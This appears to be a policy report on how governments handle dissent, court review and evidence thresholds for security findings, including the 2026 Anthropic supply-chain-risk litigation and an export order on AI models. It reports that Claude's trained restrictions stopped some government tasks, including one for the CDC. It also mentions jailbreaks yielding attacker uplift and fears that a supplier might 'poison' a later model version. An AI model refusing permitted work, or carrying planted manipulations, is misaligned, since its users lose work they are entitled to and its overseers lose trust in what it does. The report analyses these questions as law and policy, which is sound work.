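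The CIA released a public version three days after the classified one. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two and finds that the public version named none of the dissenting agencies. It also omitted the list of confidence levels and dropped the words "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. Readers learned that "most intelligence specialists" believed the tubes were for centrifuges and "some" believed they were for conventional weapons, but not that the "some" included the government's nuclear experts. The public version also left out the US Air Force's dissent about Iraqi drones, although the Air Force knew most about drones. A few changes made the threat look smaller. For example, the public version left out a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered germs.

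The official in charge said he had removed "we" for style, because he did not know which agency would appear as the author. His colleagues said that Iraq could learn from a disclosed split between agencies which cover story Americans would find believable. That concern is reasonable in general, but hiding the agencies' names protected very little because the public version had already mentioned conventional weapons as an explanation.

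Other accounts also left out the dissent. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research group that investigated the tubes, when senior officials first spoke about them in September 2002, they did so as if nobody disagreed, and several government analysts said they were under pressure to keep quiet in public. In December the CIA wrote a "U.S. analysis" of Iraq's weapons declaration that omitted both agencies' views on the tubes. A State Department analyst complained by email, but a second version two weeks later still omitted those views.

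The Energy Department may also have dissented less than it wanted to. Its September 2002 technical note, *Iraq* (US Department of Energy, 2002), disputed the claim about the tubes but accepted the view that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association, one of the department's analysts later attributed this to its reluctance to say otherwise before the war. Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes a senior intelligence officer who thought the position had "made sense politically". Counting printed dissents would therefore have underestimated the amount of doubt.

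The Iraq Survey Group concluded after the invasion that the tubes were best explained as parts for rockets, and that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. But no agency seriously dissented from the estimate's claims about biological weapons, which were also wrong. Agencies that rely on the same bad source may have no reason to disagree, and then dissent cannot correct the finding.

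### Procedures that require an answer

The agencies that lost the argument in 2002 could print their views, but nobody had to answer them. An analyst who thinks politics has distorted a report can also complain to an ombudsman. The CIA created this post in 1992 to advise analysts confidentially and look into their complaints informally. In June 2002 the CIA's counterterrorism centre published a paper on Iraq's links to al-Qaeda without the agreement of the agency's Middle East analysts. The ombudsman received a complaint four days later, after the paper had reached policymakers.

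The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has two formal procedures for dissent. Staff who help write or review a draft can file a "non-concurrence" before it becomes the agency's position. Once a position is official, any employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion". Under the NRC's (2023) rules for these opinions, a panel of normally three experts, usually including one the dissenter suggested, reviews the argument. Panel members should not have helped form the disputed position or have authority over the dissenter. They advise a senior manager, who can disagree with them but must explain the decision in writing. Employees, but not contractors, can then appeal to the head of staff or the commissioners.

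The panel should ignore the dissenter's motives and qualifications. That makes sense because other people can check a technical argument for themselves.

Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff use the two procedures at most ten times a year, while the NRC makes thousands of decisions. The article does not report how often dissenters win, so the figure does not show how well the procedures work.

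The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires each of its centres to have a process for scientific disputes, and a staff guide sets out what that process must include (FDA, 2009). In the centre for vaccines and other biological products, for example, dissenters explain their disagreement on a standard form. If lower managers can't settle it, the FDA's procedure for that centre requires the director to address it within 30 calendar days of receiving the complete file. The dissenter can then appeal to the agency's leadership.

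In 2016, an FDA official used the agency-wide appeal in a dispute over eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, wanted to approve it on limited evidence. Ellis Unger, a senior official under her, appealed in July. In September the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, let Woodcock's decision stand, and the agency approved the drug. It also published the documents from the dispute, so doctors and patients could read why Unger thought the evidence was too weak.

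NASA introduced its formal dissent process after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers had asked for pictures of the damage but never got them. The investigators wrote that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. NASA's rules now let anyone on a project ask for a formal dissent. Where time allows, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their separate arguments. The dispute then goes to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to the head of NASA. A project manager may go ahead before the dispute is resolved, but must tell those higher up.

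In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* before engineers had redesigned another part of the foam. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle were damaged. *Discovery* returned safely, but the dissenters may still have been right, since even a launch with a one in fifty chance of disaster usually ends well. Griffin had to hear their objection and take responsibility for rejecting it.

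The procedures differ most in who must answer and whether the decision waits:

| Procedure | Who may use it | Who must answer | Time limit | Does the decision wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent printed in an estimate | Agencies that took part | Nobody | None | No |
| CIA ombudsman | Anyone who suspects biased analysis | The ombudsman, informally | No formal timetable | No |
| NRC non-concurrence | Staff who write or review a draft | The managers responsible | Target of 11–15 business days | It can delay the draft |
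| NRC differing professional opinion | Employees and contractors | A senior manager, in writing | Target of 11–21 business days | No, the position is already official |
| FDA scientific dispute | Staff who disagree on the science | The centre's director, if nobody settles it earlier | 30 calendar days in the biologics centre | It did for eteplirsen |
| NASA formal dissent | Anyone on a project | The next level of management | No fixed limit | Normally, but managers may go ahead |

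### Experiments on dissent

An organisation in which everybody agrees could appoint somebody to disagree. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether this works as well as having a real dissenter. Some groups included a person who truly held a minority view, while others included a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the majority. The group either didn't know the devil's advocate's real view, knew that it matched the argument, or knew that it didn't. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate.

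An assigned critic may be better than none. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) pooled laboratory experiments and found that people who received a devil's advocate's critique of a plan generally made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. The results were less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which people hear the case for a plan and then for an opposing one.

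These results support looking for people who really disagree before appointing someone to argue a position they don't hold. They are weaker evidence about government agencies, because laboratory groups typically work together briefly on an invented problem and their members' careers aren't at stake. Real dissenters might be less useful in an agency where colleagues have heard their arguments for months, or more useful because they know things the majority doesn't. Nemeth and colleagues also measured the solutions people produced, whereas a finding of danger should be judged by whether it is correct.

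Agencies have also tried to build disagreement into an analyst's own reasoning. In the "analysis of competing hypotheses", the analyst lists several explanations, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Applied to the tubes, the method should have exposed a weakness in the CIA's argument. The CIA stressed that every agency agreed the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, but that could also be true if Iraq wanted them for rockets.

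In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes, was mixed, and the method may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. The study is more relevant to agencies than one on students would be, but a test of 50 people on one artificial problem can't settle whether the method ever helps.

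*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. Officials could similarly ask several testers how likely a model is to give attackers new abilities, before any of them hears the others' answers, and average their answers. They should still publish the range, because an average of 50% could come from testers who all said 50% or from testers who said 10% and 90%.

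### Retaliation

These procedures depend on people being willing to use them. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for US intelligence agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the United States. President Trump had claimed the opposite a month earlier when he invoked a 1798 wartime law to deport alleged members. The FBI partly disagreed with the council because its analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members travel to the United States, and the council recorded this disagreement in the assessment.

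In May, after the assessment became public, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working with the president to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Officials accused the two of bias against Trump, but this general accusation did not identify any mistake in the assessment. *The New York Times* reported that Gabbard's acting chief of staff had earlier emailed to ask for changes so that the assessment would not be "used against" her or the president. The email and the timing suggest that the assessment's conclusion contributed to the removals, but they do not prove it, because Gabbard's office may have had other complaints about the two officials.

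A rule that protected only dissenters would not have covered Collins and Langan-Riekhof, who had led the council that reached the main finding, from which the FBI dissented. In a dispute over an AI model, a testing team could be in the same position if it found no uplift after a minister had already announced a ban. It would need protection for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, whether or not it had formally dissented.

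The damage from retaliation is hard to measure because it consists largely of objections that nobody makes. The NRC forbids reprisals and lets employees dissent through a manager who keeps their names secret, but it warns them that it can't guarantee secrecy, partly because its records may become public under freedom of information law. In a small team of AI testers, colleagues could probably guess who wrote an unsigned technical objection.

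### A dissent rule for findings about AI models

The experience with the tubes suggests that a rule for AI findings should name the technical bodies whose views count, and on which questions. In the United States, CAISI might judge what a model can do, and the NSA whether attackers could do the same without the model. Each would record that it agreed, disagreed or had not reviewed the evidence. The last option matters because readers can mistake silence for agreement. Under such a rule, readers of the finding against Fable 5 would have known in June that other agencies had not reviewed the order. Congress did not hear this until July. Outside scientists could also fill this role, as the EU's scientific panel does in a more limited way.

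Agencies would also need to agree on who decides. The FDA advises its staff to establish early in a dispute who will decide and exactly what the question is. Without that agreement, an agency might spend days persuading the Commerce Department while the White House was making the decision.

Whoever signs the finding should answer each dissent in writing, stating what test would settle the disagreement and whether anyone has run it. If a CIA manager had been required to write that the agency had not looked up the Italian rocket's specifications, he or she would probably have looked them up. The equivalent test on 12 June was to run Amazon's requests on other models. The affected company's right to answer cannot replace this requirement, because government testers may have seen secret evidence that the company has not.

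The dissent and the reply should then appear in every summary, including the public one. The NRC follows part of this rule. When its staff asked the commissioners to approve changes to reactor inspections, the NRC paper included a colleague's non-concurrence and the manager's reply, but in an attachment the public could not see. A short public statement can usually be informative without revealing secret methods. It could read: "The government's testing centre disagrees that this model gives attackers new abilities, because two free models answered the same requests. No other agency has reviewed the tests."

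### Dissent as a way to stall

Officials might reasonably worry that one stubborn colleague could hold up an urgent restriction. The NRC used to aim to resolve differing professional opinions within 135 business days, about six months, and sometimes took longer. Mike King, who runs its staff, told Nuclear News that many of the disputes were not very important for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors and would benefit from faster licensing, also wanted the NRC to base its response on how much the issue mattered for safety.

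In March 2026 the NRC cut its target to between 11 and 21 business days. It now ranks disputes by their importance to safety, refuses to review the same issue twice, and lets staff assigned to a dispute work on it full-time. Two trials of the new process for non-concurrences averaged 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past. The trials show that a written answer need not take months, but two cases are too few to show that the reviews are as thorough as before.

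Even the new targets are slow for an AI model. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted about 11 business days, so a reply that met the NRC's shortest target would have arrived as the controls ended. The FDA's veterinary centre lets staff take urgent public health disputes straight to its director for a faster decision, and a government could do the same for AI findings. It could impose an interim order immediately and give officials five working days to answer any dissent. Five days is a judgment call, but officials could usually run the same requests on a few other models in less time.

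Officials could still ignore the dissent once the order was in force. To prevent this, the order could lapse if they missed the deadline for responding. A dissenter could not prolong the process, because officials would have to answer the objection but not persuade the person who made it. The same deadline should apply when a tester thinks a model is too dangerous to leave on the market and officials have decided to do nothing. There is then no order to lapse, so an unanswered dissent should go to someone more senior with the power to impose one.

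## How courts have reviewed security findings

American courts have rejected some findings that a company threatened national security, usually because officials withheld their evidence from the company or had very little. Courts have much less power over export-control orders, such as the one against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### What a court normally asks

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a company harmed by a federal agency's decision can usually ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge reviews the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had when it decided, and asks whether they reasonably support the decision, rather than deciding from scratch whether the agency was right. The Supreme Court explained in 1983 that an agency can fail this test by relying on factors Congress did not want it to consider, overlooking an important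 part of the problem, or giving an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. In that case, officials had scrapped a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags without considering whether to require airbags alone.

The agency must also defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, not ones its lawyers thought of later, and those reasons must be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that officials had contrived it.

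A judge reviewing a finding about an AI model could ask whether the file contained a test of the model, whether officials had the results before they acted, and whether they had considered the developer's claim that other models could do the same. If the answer to all three questions was yes, the judge would usually uphold the finding.

### The exemption for export controls

Congress exempted almost all Commerce Department actions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from these requirements. The department does not have to invite public comment on a new control, and companies cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge one in court. An export law from 1979 had a similar exemption. The exemption is reasonable because controls often depend on secret intelligence and a long comment period would give buyers time to stock up. But it means a court could not have struck down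 the June order simply because Commerce had too little evidence in its files.

A company can still sue on two grounds. It can argue that the Commerce Department violated the Constitution, for example by denying it a fair hearing, or that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it. FedEx made both arguments in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. It objected to rules that it said made it responsible for checking the contents of millions of packages. The judge dismissed the suit, and an appeals court agreed in 2022 that the department had not clearly exceeded its powers.

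A court can decide arguments about the department's powers without examining the evidence. The right to a fair hearing is more useful to a company that wants to see the evidence officials hold.

### A right to see some of the evidence

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases, decided that the deal was a security risk, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The committee had let Ralls submit information and answer questions but had not shown it any of the evidence.

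In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that Ralls could challenge the procedure behind the president's decision as unfair, even though Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision itself. The court ruled that the government should have told the company about the planned action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. A developer facing an export order could make the same argument, because Congress has restricted court review of those orders too.

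But the judges did not ask whether the wind farms endangered the Navy. The government could have listened to Ralls and then issued the same order. The two sides settled in 2015. The ruling also covered only unclassified evidence. If officials classified the one test that supported a finding about a model, a developer with the same right might see almost none of the evidence.

### Thin evidence and untested predictions

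In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), the court came closer to judging the evidence. That January, the Pentagon had labelled Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and other electronics, a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. By law, the label applied only to companies controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military or certain parts of the government. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence, and on a state award its founder had received for service to Chinese socialism.

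Judge Rudolph Contreras found this evidence far too weak. Ordinary consumer products used 5G and AI, and hundreds of business leaders, including the head of an infant-formula company, had received the award. He blocked the label in March because Xiaomi was likely to win its case, and the Pentagon agreed to drop it in May. The Pentagon's facts were true, but they would have been almost as likely if Xiaomi had no military ties. Narrow jailbreaks are weak evidence that one model is unusually dangerous for the same reason.

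The Supreme Court was much more deferential in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The government argued that China could use TikTok to gather data on its 170 million American users. It cited the amount of data the app collects, Chinese laws that require companies to assist the state, and China's long effort to gather information about Americans. TikTok replied that China had easier ways to get such data. All nine justices upheld the law. They reasoned that even if China had not yet used ByteDance in this way, the government could reasonably infer from substantial evidence that China might do so.

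Courts have good reason to defer to a prediction like this, because nobody can test in advance what the Chinese government will do. They have less reason to defer to a claim that a model gives attackers new abilities, because testers can often check it. The justices were also reviewing a law passed by Congress, whereas the June order was a letter from one department.

### Two rulings on the Pentagon's label for Anthropic

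In 2026 two courts examined much the same evidence about Anthropic and reached opposite results. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On Friday 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that he was directing the department to label the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or tamper with its product. The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated the following Monday by Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Hegseth made the formal finding on Tuesday.

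Hegseth relied on two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but Lin found nothing in the record to explain how. Anthropic's staff stated under oath that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new version first. The government's lawyers did not dispute this and instead raised the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a later version.

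Other parts of the record also looked as if officials had assembled them after the decision:

- The government cited a news article about Amodei's criticism of the Pentagon, but its own index dated the article to the day after the formal finding.
- Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but no document showed that anyone had considered one.
- The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief. Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it instead.
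- The day after Hegseth signed the finding, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case, but this objection is the best argument for the Pentagon's position. A commander may have reason to avoid a model that could refuse a task, even if the supplier is honest about its restrictions.

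That argument prevailed on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its finding. They cited the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, times when those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version for ever.

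| Question | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Did Anthropic's openness about its restrictions matter? | Yes, the law is about covert acts | No, the law does not require a bad motive |
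| Had the Pentagon properly ruled out milder measures? | No, there was no sign that anyone had considered them | Yes, it could choose a clean break |
| Was it lawful to give Anthropic no hearing beforehand? | No, the government had shown no urgency | Yes, a prompt hearing afterwards was enough |
| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The statutes explain much of the difference. Bot Mutiny quotes the D.C. Circuit majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts also disagreed about why officials had acted, which is a question of fact, and treated the same technical evidence differently. One of Claude's refusals had affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not the one built for national security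 work, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the Pentagon's loss of trust could be enough to justify the label. Lin thought unpredictability proved little about Anthropic, since the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

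Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit over the meaning of the statute, arguing that "manipulate", in a list that began with sabotage, covered only deliberate and deceptive acts. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and notes that the majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" on national security.

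The majority's treatment of the lack of a hearing should worry developers more. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, about two weeks after imposing the label, and Hegseth rejected Anthropic's reply on 3 June. The majority thought any earlier failure to give notice was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. But by then Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, and officials are probably easier to persuade before they announce a decision.

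In August another D.C. Circuit panel had been stricter about the Pentagon's "Chinese military company" label for Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker. As Lin described that ruling, officials must disclose their unclassified evidence and hear the company's reply before they label it, unless they can show a particular need for urgency. The panel still left the label in place while the Pentagon fixed its procedure. The statute used against Anthropic allows officials to delay notice when national security urgently requires action.

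On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it agrees, the label under the broader statute remains in force, while Lin's ruling blocks the one under the narrower statute.

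### The legal basis of the June 2026 letter

The June order rested on different law. Commerce's private notice to Anthropic was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One, a regulation, restricts exports for military intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

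Neither the regulation nor the Act fitted the order neatly. The letter covered foreign nationals from every country, but the regulation covers only a short list of countries. The Act directs several departments to work together to identify emerging technologies and to consider whether other countries are developing them. If the departments had not done this for models like Fable 5, a challenger could have argued that Commerce skipped a required step. Jeffrey Kessler's testimony that other agencies had not reviewed the order would have supported that argument, though officials might have replied that they had already identified AI models as a group.

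A more basic question was whether Anthropic exported anything when a foreigner used Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguished three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

1. **The model's weights.** Handing these to a foreigner would fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model.
2. **The model's answers.** Some might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped build attack software.
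3. **Access to the running model.** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

Rozenshtein had supported Anthropic in the Pentagon case but thought export law gave the government a plausible basis for the order. The *Harvard Law Review* essay was more sceptical. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it reveals the technology itself. A customer who types a question sees an answer, not the weights or code. Commerce might have replied that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on thousands of answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct from the version a computer runs. The regulations still do not treat giving that version to a foreigner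 inside the country as an export.

The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it, although legislators also pass bills to remove uncertainty. Commerce would have had a better chance with the theory about answers. That theory might also have forced a court to consider the evidence, because a ban on all access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. A court could have accepted or rejected the other theories without deciding whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

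A judge who did reach the evidence would have needed a standard for judging it. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the government has never published which test results lead to which restrictions. Officials could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, or only models that give adversaries uplift. Anthropic's comparison with other models would have been irrelevant under the first rule but might have decided the case under the second.

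### The case that ended before a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order on 23 June. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the shutdown an "existential" threat to its business. Legion asked the court to strike down the order and planned to seek a temporary block. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act.

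Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the suit. No court decided whether access was an export or whether the government had enough evidence. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". "Without evidence" was an overstatement, because Amazon's report existed, but nobody had shown in court that it was enough. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's published overview of the June order is not a neutral source.

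Anthropic did not join the suit. When asked about it, the company pointed to a statement thanking the administration for its partnership. It was still negotiating with the department to get its models back, which gave it a reason not to sue.

A lawsuit against the June controls could have moved quickly enough to matter. The controls lasted 18 days, and Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's label 17 days after Anthropic sued. But the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference with the military during a conflict. Although the court expedited the case, it didn't issue a decision until September, 200 days after Anthropic sued.

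### Answering evidence that officials cannot publish

Secrecy is easiest to defend when disclosing the evidence could cause harm. A working jailbreak may be only a few lines of text, which anyone could copy from a court file, and it might still work on other companies' models after the first developer has fixed the problem. Intelligence about who is misusing a model could expose an informant. Advance notice can also be risky. Courts allow the government to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before telling the group, which could otherwise move it. Similarly, a hostile user who learned that a model was about to go offline could spend the last few hours extracting as much help as possible.

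Most of these arguments are reasons to keep evidence from the public, but they apply much less to the developer. Anthropic needed to know how Amazon's jailbreak worked in order to block it. It already protects the model's weights, which would be far more useful to an attacker than one bypass. If the secret concerns a suspected user, officials could give the developer a range of dates and a description of the activity, and the developer could search its logs without learning who had informed on the user. The risk from advance notice may justify restricting the model before showing the developer the evidence, but the developer could still see it the same day.

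Officials can also claim secrecy when they do not need it. In the California case, the government defended its failure to give notice partly by citing a law that allows it to limit disclosure. Lin observed that the government had then filed its entire record publicly.

When some evidence really must stay secret, courts have several ways to let the affected company answer it:

| Method | Who sees the secret evidence | Main weakness |
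|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | Only the government and the court | The summary may omit the detail that would disprove the claim |
| Cleared counsel | The company's lawyer, with a security clearance | The lawyer may be unable to discuss it with the company's engineers |
| Private review | The judge | The judge hears only the government's side |
| Special advocate, used in Britain | A cleared lawyer appointed to represent the company's interests | After seeing the evidence, the advocate generally cannot talk to the company without permission |

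In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the Treasury's decision to freeze the money of an Islamic charity in Oregon, which rested partly on classified evidence. The judges held that the Treasury should have offered the charity an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. They upheld the decision anyway because they thought neither step would have changed it, though judges who have heard only one side may not be able to tell what the other side would have found.

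In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court did not consider the classified evidence that the government had submitted. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he was glad, because secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns. Excluding classified evidence works only when the public evidence is strong enough to support the finding.

British courts began using special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised the way Britain reviewed deportations on security grounds. An advocate can challenge both the secret evidence and the government's claim that it must remain secret. But many advocates have called the procedure inherently unfair because they cannot ask the accused, who may be the only person who knows why an accusation is wrong. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects under strict curfews and similar controls must receive enough detail about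 the allegations to instruct their advocates.

When the evidence is a jailbreak, the developer most needs an engineer to see it. A lawyer or judge could not tell from reading Amazon's prompts whether an older model would also have answered them. The court could let a cleared expert chosen by the developer run the prompts, under an order not to disclose them, and then publish a summary of the results that omits the prompts. It would be difficult to copy the attack from that summary, though a few words describing the method are sometimes enough. In that case, the court could delay the summary until the developer had blocked the technique.

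### What a court record cannot settle

Judges examine an agency's reasons and procedure more closely than whether its finding is technically correct. Xiaomi might have had military ties that the Pentagon failed to document. The D.C. Circuit upheld the label in the Anthropic litigation, but Claude might still have performed every lawful task the Pentagon gave it. Neither court in that litigation examined how often the military version of Claude refused requests, although the Pentagon could have measured this.

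A court can also accept a technical claim as fact because nobody disputes it. Lin accepted that Anthropic could not interfere with models already on Pentagon systems because the company's staff had sworn to it and the government offered no contrary evidence. The claim is probably true, since the government had access to the systems and good reason to challenge it, but Lin did not need an independent expert to check it.

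The rulings are also a poor guide to how often security findings are wrong. Ralls settled, the Pentagon gave up its case against Xiaomi, and Legion withdrew. Many companies never sue, because they lack the money or need the government's goodwill. Others may stay out of court because they know the finding is correct. A count of judgments would miss all of these, so it could make officials look more or less careful than they are.

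## How certain a government should be before it acts

Courts mostly review restrictions after officials have imposed them. Before acting, officials have to decide how likely a danger must be to justify a restriction. That threshold depends on how much harm would result from restricting a safe model and how much from leaving a dangerous one unrestricted.

### The basic rule

Suppose officials must either restrict a model or leave it alone, and cannot learn anything more first. Call the probability that the danger is real *p*. Restricting a harmless model has a cost, *R*, and leaving a dangerous one alone has another, *M*. On average, restricting costs (1 − *p*) × *R* and leaving the model alone costs *p* × *M*, so restricting is the cheaper choice when

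*p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *M*)

If a mistaken restriction causes 1 unit of harm and a missed danger causes 9, the threshold for restricting a model is a 10% probability that it is dangerous. At that probability, restricting it and leaving it unrestricted each cause 0.9 units of harm on average. The harm values here and in the later examples are illustrative.

Doctors have used this rule since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating somebody who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating somebody who doesn't. This is the same formula, with *B* corresponding to the harm from a missed danger and *H* to the harm from a mistaken restriction. The threshold can vary greatly. *Piloting a new method to estimate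 action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before they give chemotherapy.

In *Burden of Proof*, the legal scholar Kaplow (2012) reached a similar conclusion about rules that permit or forbid future conduct. The right threshold could be very high or very low, and "more likely than not" would be right only if the two mistakes were equally harmful. Kaplow also points out that prohibiting a harmful activity sacrifices whatever benefits it had. A shutdown takes a model away from honest users even when the danger is real. If it prevents harm worth 10 and users lose benefits worth 1, the net harm from missing a real danger is 9. When users lose the same amount whether or not the model is dangerous, the threshold is simply their loss divided by the harm the shutdown would prevent, or 1 ÷ 10.

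Officials also have to avoid counting the same fact twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about this in the case of recurrent blood clots, where a new clot is both the disease and the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. In the examples here, *p* is the probability that a jailbreak gives users a dangerous capability. If users could get the same help elsewhere, that already reduces the harm a restriction would prevent, so it should not also lower *p*.

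### What moves the threshold

Milder measures need less certainty, while measures that prevent little harm need more:

| Measure | Cost to users | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, when no other tool offers the capability | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Patch and monitoring, when no other tool offers it | 0.1 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Shutdown, when other tools would still allow 60% of the harm | 1 | 4 | 25% |
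| Shutdown, when other tools would still allow 80% | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Shutdown, when other tools would still allow 95% | 1 | 0.5 | Never |

In the last row, officials should leave the model alone even if they are certain that the jailbreak works. Once a patch is available, they should prefer a shutdown only if they are more than 15% certain, instead of 10%, because a shutdown costs 0.9 more than the patch and prevents 6 more in harm.

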